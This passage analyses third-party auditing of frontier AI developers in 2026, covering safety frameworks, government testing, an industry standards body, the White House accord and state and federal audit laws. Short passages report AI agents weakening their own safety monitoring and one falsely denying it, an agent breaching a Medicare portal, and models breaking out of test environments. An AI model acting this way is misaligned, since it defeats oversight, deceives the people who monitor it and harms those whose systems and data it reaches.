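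The split matters for audits because an auditor checking compliance with the legally required framework might never look at the voluntary one, even if the more ambitious promises are there. Companies have a reason to leave those promises in the voluntary framework, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the legally required one, while breaking the voluntary one mainly does some damage to its reputation.

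### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 percent, meaning the framework doesn't mention the practice, to 100 percent. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

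A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between this composite and the median was widest for governance, where the composite scored 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. This undercuts the argument that companies are waiting for the science to mature, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor does not require a better biology test.

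The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to June 3, 2026, from public sources and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Overall, July 2026 |
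|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C- | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F |

OpenAI had a C+ overall in the previous edition, while Meta rose from a D. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed.

Anthropic ranks first in both gradings and no developer does well in either, but the gradings aren't fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel did the scoring. Some panelists also have a position in the debate. Sneha Revanur, for example, runs Encode, which sponsored SB 53. A developer could fairly ask for a second panel, though none of this makes the grades wrong.

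A bigger limitation is that both exercises rely mostly on what companies write about themselves. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether staff keep it. The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful and can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. A developer could therefore raise its grade by writing a better document.

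### What companies admit

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and listed four shortfalls. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one area, run tests that weren't designed to provide the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that none posed more than minimal risk.

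Few companies volunteer a list like this, and it is good evidence that somebody at Anthropic was checking. The company's response to the late tests is less reassuring. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be true, but an outside auditor would have recorded the breach and left the rule unchanged.

Anthropic also assesses its own progress. By January 2027, it aimed to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed this goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run from April to September. This is a better kind of self-assessment than most because Anthropic measured the system against outsiders' results.

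OpenAI has admitted to more serious failures. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Later that month it described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI's willingness to publish this suggests that it wasn't only trying to look good. But the cases also reveal a weakness in internal controls, since a developer can't report what its monitoring no longer records.

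The worst case for self-reporting is a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the government heard about it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI knew in June, it took about three months to tell the government. If it found out later, its monitoring had missed the breach for weeks or months.

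A list of admitted cases also doesn't show how many the company missed or left out. An auditor with access to the logs could estimate this by searching independently. If the auditor found 10 cases, 6 of which were among the 19 that OpenAI had published, that would suggest OpenAI had published about 60 percent of its cases, or 19 out of roughly 32. The true total would probably be higher, because cases a company's staff overlook tend to be hard for an auditor to find too.

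## Government testing, industry bodies and voluntary audits

Outsiders can look for problems a company missed without a law requiring the company to give them access. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let government scientists test their models. In 2026 President Trump invited developers to submit models for federal review, the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry standards body, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. Advocates in California want to give some protection in court to companies that volunteer for outside checks. Developers can decline any of these arrangements, at least at first, which is much of their appeal compared with a mandate.

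| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the result | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Nobody; the institute does the testing | The institute and the developer; the public sees what they publish | Advice, which the developer can ignore |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody; federal agencies do the testing | The agencies, and the developer "as appropriate" | The order doesn't specify |
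| Hassabis's standards body | The body tests models itself, with help from agencies and auditors | Not specified | At first nothing binding; later, no US release until the model passes |
| Voluntary verifiers (SB 813) | The developer, from those the state registers | The developer, which could cite a pass in court | No certificate, so no legal protection |
| White House accord | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The developer fixes the problem, and the committee checks that it has |

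### Testing by government institutes

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States soon founded its own, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, and published accounts of both tests. The agreements gave neither institute the power to stop a release.

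A developer has good reasons to prefer a government tester to a private auditor. Officials with security clearances can know things about weapons and foreign hackers that an accounting firm doesn't, and they don't work for the developer's rivals. They also test the model rather than the company's conduct, which creates less legal risk. If CAISI tested Calder's model, its specialists might find a way through the biology filters, which the Illinois auditor never tried to do. But they would have no reason to read Calder's old test logs, so they wouldn't discover that staff had broken a promise.

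Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on politicians. Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July 2026 after about three months in the job. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that nobody gave a reason, though observers believe CAISI had lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI. The administration had already replaced its original choice for director, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A developer's former staff arguably should not test its models, but barring them from all testing would exclude many of the people who know how to do it.

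### The June 2026 executive order

Alarm about hacking led to the executive order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security holes in the world's software, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped convene an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday (2026). He signed a revised version on June 2. The revision cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

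Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure. The period therefore ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

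The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. Calder's new model, which triggered the company's own warning about biological weapons, would not be reviewed unless it was also exceptionally good at hacking.

Before the May draft, some officials had publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order rules out such a system by stating that it authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. It does not specify what officials should do if a model alarms them.

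Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. They had reason to, since it offered them early warning of the government's worries with a delay of at most a month and no new penalties. So did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, though he complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled in its first year. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but draws attention to how much machinery it sets up. A later Congress could make the review compulsory without designing one from scratch.

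Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but he told the Associated Press that giving the NSA's director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent". He said the government could use it against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a finding was honest or retaliatory.

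The rules of the review are also secret. Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether the framework would be published. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, but noted that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. In a September 9 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked Trump to release the framework. They argued in the letter, published by ARI (2026), that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and makes regulatory capture more likely. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree about regulation.

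The critics are right that the framework should be published, but probably wrong if they want the tests published too. Attackers would learn from published hacking tests what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models on the answers. Publishing the rules on who does the testing, how long it takes and how a company can contest a result carries neither risk. The coalition accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts.

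Events that June also cast doubt on whether government testing was voluntary. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then to the public in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

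A developer that declines a review, or does badly in one, may therefore still face consequences under other laws, which it cannot predict. A mandate with published criteria would arguably be less burdensome, and some developers may have come to accept legislation partly for this reason.

### A self-regulator for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the June crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". On July 14 he proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

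In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the AI industry provide most of the body's funding, because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. He told Axios that independent members should hold most of the seats on its board. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had published its weights. Unlike the state laws, this capability threshold would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power.

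Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would test the models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies on national security. The staff would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write tests that developers had never seen, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before a developer could deploy it in the United States.

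That last step makes the proposal much stricter than it first appears. No American law lets an outside body keep a model off the market for failing a safety test, and Illinois lets a developer release a model before its auditor has started work. Hassabis also wants the proposed body to have the power to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers become serious enough. His plan would start as voluntary and later become a licensing system, but he sets no date for the change and no test for when the process is good enough.

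Support was unusually broad. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally opposed tech regulation, saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. The supporters may have had different versions in mind, since Sacks is unlikely to support the compulsory stage.

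Critics pointed to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting examined the first year in which FINRA could label a high-risk brokerage "restricted". FINRA gave no firm the label, but SLCG counted at least 13 that should have received it. SLCG advises law firms on securities litigation, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but FINRA's count of zero could be right only if SLCG were wrong about all 13.

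Yoshua Bengio objected to the voluntary stage. He understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards. Kahn adds that a rule about releases in the American market wouldn't cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

Developers then pursued a weaker version than the one Hassabis described. In July the administration was considering a body under SEC oversight, according to Bloomberg reporting that Kahn cites. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they were reportedly planning to go ahead without it (Stan, 2026,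 *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

According to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the plan for a public-private partnership had stalled, and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would instead operate without government supervision, starting at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. It would turn the companies' voluntary promises into detailed standards, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. The organizers had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to CAISI. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan to run it. Krishnan was a White House AI adviser until June and previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had argued in 2024 that auditors had no standards to work from.

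Without government involvement, the new authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective, even according to FINRA's critics. Most American brokerages must belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so expulsion can end a firm. If the new authority expelled a developer, the developer could still sell its models. The authority would also depend on its members for money, and a member that disliked a finding could threaten to leave.

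Meta may not join an industry standards body. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Musk suggested that September that developers, including three or four leading Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and each company would have to show its unreleased models to competitors.

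Even a weak authority could help define what an AI auditor should know and what standards it should apply. BSA and other opponents of mandates complain that nobody has done this. Three leading developers could write those definitions faster than a legislature could, and a later law could adopt them, but the developers might write definitions that suit themselves.

### Legal protection for companies that volunteer

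California's SB 813 would encourage voluntary audits by giving some legal protection to developers that an IVO certifies as meeting a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety. Axios' *Bill spotlight* credits the idea to Fathom, with help from Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who became a fellow there. After the bill stalled in 2025, Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, promised a refined version with a different form of legal protection. The text that BSA opposed in August 2026 would make a company's audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Connecticut has a pilot of the voluntary model.

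Suppose Calder expects a 2 percent chance each year of losing a lawsuit worth $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million. If certification halved that chance, it would be worth $5 million a year, and Calder would pay a verifier $3 million for it. Nobody would have to threaten Calder with a fine, and the state would need few inspectors. Even without legal protection, a certificate can pay for itself if hospitals and banks prefer to buy from certified developers.

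Developers with poor safeguards most need an outside audit but are the least likely to ask for one. They expect to fail, so they would pay $3 million for nothing, or for a damaging document that a plaintiff might obtain.

Customers and juries might correct for this by treating the lack of a certificate as a bad sign. Once most developers had one, the rest would face pressure to get certified or explain why they hadn't. BSA fears this outcome and predicts that voluntary audits will become compulsory in practice. Some critics call the scheme toothless and others call it a disguised mandate. Which description is more accurate depends on how much weight buyers and courts come to give the certificate.

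Legal protection may also make it harder for victims to win compensation if a verifier carelessly certifies a developer whose model then hurts someone. Freedman claims only that certification leaves "less risk than the industry standard". For that to be true, the state has to be willing to remove bad verifiers from its register, especially since developers would choose which verifier to use.

### The White House accord

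On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Musk for xAI. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI, rather than a term for machines far beyond human ability.

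The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. Each company promises four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
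- **An internal team.** This team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This party independently assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them.

This is close to the three lines of defense that banks use, with an outside party added. The clause on hacking was a response to recent embarrassing incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta had each admitted to models acting outside the environments set up for testing them.

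Under the accord, the signatories will hold regular meetings to update their standards. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Until that happens, nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

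Zuckerberg made the fullest case for it. He said that the companies wanted to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes him as calling this "an accord that the whole industry could come to". His claim has some support, since Meta accepted an outside auditor on these terms even though it had refused to sign the EU code and Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied against a standards body two weeks earlier. The likely attraction is that each company keeps control of its own rules and picks its own auditor. The signatures of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI show that they will accept a voluntary audit, but not that any of them would accept one required by law. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU code, are not among the six signatories.

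Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks, a Trump adviser who did not sign it, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Sacks's view prevails, opponents of legislation could weaken the case for it by arguing that audits are already happening.

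The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

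The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards it will audit against. The board committees are unlikely to have a finished audit when they meet in January.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so she stands to gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her point about conflicts of interest still holds, because the Illinois law bans financial ties between auditor and developer and the accord does not. She also concedes that traditional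 auditors don't automatically know how to test a model, and that audits should be affordable for smaller developers.

The audit's scope is narrow, or at least easy to narrow. An auditor who asks whether controls are "operating as intended" takes the company's intentions as given. Calder intended its filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. One auditor might check that the filters were switched on and that staff reviewed the alerts. Another might hire specialists to attack the filters for a month. Both could say they had followed the accord, and Calder would choose which auditor to hire.

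The accord doesn't require a company to publish an audit, or even a summary. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the accord gives no role to the task force, CAISI or the public. This fits badly with Zuckerberg's stated purpose, since customers can't draw much confidence from a report they never see. A company with a good result would probably publish it voluntarily, leaving readers to guess about the others.

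Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology listed what outside testing needs in order to work: standards of measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The accord divides responsibilities reasonably well and includes a promise to fix problems. But each company's own directors judge whether it has kept that promise, and companies don't have to tell any outsider about a failure.

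Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord also sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no report for a year, and still meet every deadline.

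## The case for a legal mandate, and the shift of 2026

A company that signed the White House accord and then ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Advocates of a legal mandate want outside scrutiny that a developer can't decline or drop. Until recently they were mostly researchers, campaigners and legislators. Two companies that a mandate would cover joined them in June 2026, Anthropic with its Advanced AI Framework and OpenAI with *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for federal law.

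### Why advocates want a law

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote third-party audits. He and his colleagues base much of their case for auditing on safety staff's conflict of interest. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI largely agreed with him. Anthropic wrote that "Self-assessment is not enough", and OpenAI called for "more than voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions".

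The conflict of interest is a reason to bring in an outside reviewer, but a company can do that without a law, as Anthropic did with METR. A legal mandate also covers developers that would never invite a reviewer, and it stops a developer from ending the reviews after an unwelcome one. A less patient company than Anthropic might not have invited the reviewers back after METR's critical review in May.

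Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its commitment to pause. A law would not fully prevent this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, a developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. If the change weakens the framework, the auditor would then check the company against the weaker version.

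As a partial remedy, the bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, so a developer could lower its promises only as far as the federal minimum. Nobody has written those rules yet. The bill lists topics they must address, such as how a company identifies its risk thresholds, but a lenient official could write rules that make a company discuss each topic and do little else.

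The best argument for binding every large developer at once is about competition. Suppose Calder and a rival have both promised an extra month of testing before a release. The month is worth $100 million to each of them in accidents avoided. If both take it, each loses $20 million in delayed sales. If only one takes it, that company loses $200 million in sales and the other gains $150 million. With these invented figures, Calder's net results are:

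| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Calder tests | +$80 million | −$100 million |
| Calder skips the tests | +$150 million | $0 |

Calder does better by skipping the tests whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore skip them and gain nothing, although each would have been $80 million better off if both had tested. Skipping gains Calder $70 million if the rival tests and $100 million if it doesn't. If p is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine, testing becomes the better choice in both cases when

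pF > $100 million.

An audit raises p, the chance that anyone finds out. If p is only 10 percent, the fine must exceed $1 billion to change Calder's choice. If an auditor who reads the test logs raises p to 90 percent, a fine of about $111 million is enough. Penalties under the Illinois law stop at $3 million, far too little in this example. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so fines could reach $111 million in about four months if a court counted every day that the untested model stayed on sale. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to Calder's losses under either law.

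Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, so developers seem to face this kind of pressure. But a mandate relieves the pressure only among the companies it covers. Calder could still lose sales to a developer below the thresholds, or foreign customers to a company that American law doesn't reach.

### Illinois passes the first audit mandate

Illinois SB 315 requires yearly compliance audits starting in January 2028. The requirement closely resembles the clause that California cut from SB 53, but California's audits would have started two years later. The rest of the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

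NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on grounds much like those trade groups had raised against SB 53. OpenAI supported it. On June 2, before the bill became law, OpenAI named it alongside the California and New York laws as the foundation for federal legislation and asked Congress for a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. In August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to count an agreement with a federal agency as compliance with state requirements.

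In its framework, Anthropic argues that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passes a strong federal law. This supports Illinois's right to pass SB 315, but the framework doesn't mention the law or endorse its contents. In its own proposal, Anthropic asks outsiders to answer a harder question than the Illinois auditor has to answer.

The governor signed SB 315 in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The bill's narrow scope may have helped it pass, since it left out the open-ended reasonable-care test that had concerned Anthropic in SB 1047.

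### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a much broader federal plan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, combined rules for frontier developers with chapters on education, jobs, cybersecurity and research. NetChoice thought the draft's audits were too aggressive, while a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

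Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the frontier rules had become a separate bill. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises protection from catastrophic risk and clear rules for developers, and Franklin stresses that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

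The bill differs from the draft in several important ways.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| What the IVO judges | Compliance and the adequacy of safeguards, twice a year | Adequacy of safeguards, at least every six months |
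| Separate compliance audit | None | Yearly, for a wider group of developers |
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI's director | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Those on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
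| Expiry | Audits and preemption end after three years | None |

Summaries of the federal plan differ on how often audits would happen and who would license the auditors, partly because some describe the draft and others describe the bill. The draft is also inconsistent about frequency. One subsection requires audits twice a year, while another lets CAISI's director demand them "more frequently than once every 12 months", a power that would be unnecessary if audits were already required every six months. Two other passages also refer to six months, so the drafters probably meant twice a year.

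The narrower role for IVOs matters most. It partly addresses the trade groups' objection that auditors have no agreed way to judge safeguards, because fewer companies would depend on those judgments while the methods are new. But a mid-sized company with a dangerous model would never have to show an IVO that its safeguards were good enough.

The bill also drops the draft's whistleblower protections, which offered double back pay to employees fired for reporting a violation. Auditors rely partly on staff speaking frankly, so the omission could weaken the audits too. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because the bill does not list them among the subjects it preempts.

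An IVO would have unusual legal protection. Victims of a catastrophe could sue one only for willful misconduct, and only over death or serious physical injury. Licensing would be the main check on IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a reason to write down their doubts.

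These requirements would take time to start. Suppose the bill became law on July 1, 2027. The Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules, and Calder would have until July 2028 to hire a compliance auditor. If the first IVO able to take on a client got its license in April 2028, Calder would have until April 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment might not arrive until October 2029.

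State duties could disappear sooner. The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the preempted areas, and it doesn't delay the ban until federal audits begin. The word "new" might spare duties already in force, but the Illinois audits would start six months after this imagined enactment, so a court could well treat them as new. If so, Calder would escape the Illinois audit in early 2028 and have no federal audit until later that year. Congress could close the gap by keeping state audits in force until federal ones begin.

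On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that the company supported parts of the bill. He endorsed the audit proposal, but it is unclear which other parts OpenAI supports or opposes. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had already asked for one in its June blueprint, but its support for the mandate in a specific bill was new.

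Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was one of them. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

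Democrats will then control both chambers, which they won in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A new version of the bill could keep its audits but change its preemption clause, which would matter to developers that want both audits and preemption.

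### What happens after a bad finding

The Illinois law, the House bill and the two companies' proposals would all require some outside scrutiny. The table compares their terms and marks where the blueprint leaves a detail open.

| | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders judge | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The same; for the largest developers, also whether safeguards are adequate | The developer's risk report and the danger of its models | Compliance with safety requirements; separately, models' abilities, safeguards and risks |
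| How often | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly audit; IVO report at least every six months | "Regularly", starting within six months of enactment | Yearly audit; CAISI test before release; other assessments periodically |
| Who picks and pays | The developer does both | The developer hires both, but the IVO needs a federal license | The developer hires the evaluator; licensing, pooled funding and random assignment are options | The developer hires the auditor; payment left open; CAISI certifies technical assessors |
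| Access | All reasonably necessary materials, unredacted | The same | The unredacted risk report and system cards, the most capable models, and answers to relevant questions | Left open |
| Publication | Developer posts a summary and redacted report | The same, for the audit and the IVO's report | Evaluator publishes its own review | Developer publishes CAISI's findings and its response; audit reports left open |
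| Power to block a release | None | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Several options, including a ban on further releases | None for CAISI |
| Preemption | None; Congress could override this state law | Transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with no expiry | Only under a federal law at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal | State laws on the same frontier risks, once a comprehensive federal law exists |

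Anthropic would have developers certify each year that they had followed their own rules, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Its framework does not call for a compliance audit. The outside evaluator would instead focus on the harder question of risk, and would publicly state whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate. OpenAI wants an outsider to check compliance and would leave much of the judgment about risk to CAISI and the assessors it certifies.

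The companies differ most over what should follow a bad finding. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a determined attacker could get past Calder's filters, so the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. Anthropic holds that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter deployment" of such models. Under the options it describes, a government agency could fine Calder, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in an extreme case, restrict the model already on sale. Anthropic suggests that policymakers could begin with something lighter.

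It also suggests limits on the agency. Officials might have to ask a court to impose any remedy, and they might be allowed to act on a risk only if the developer or its evaluator had reported it as significant. This would protect Calder from an official with a grudge, but it would also make the evaluator's conclusion far more valuable to the company, increasing its incentive to shop for a lenient evaluator. The agency would also have to stand by if its own tests found a danger the evaluator had missed.

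OpenAI would deny CAISI that power. CAISI's job would be to test models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". Calder would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, but could then release the model anyway. The blueprint would also keep federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. That wouldn't affect Calder, whose model was evaluated but did badly.

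There is a good case for OpenAI's limit. CAISI lost its director in July after about three months, and an overloaded agency with a veto could keep useful models off the market simply because it lacked staff. A government can also misuse a veto against a company it dislikes. But publication only works if customers, investors or legislators react before anyone exploits the weakness. A developer under the competitive pressure described above might decide that a week of bad headlines would hurt it less than a month's delay.

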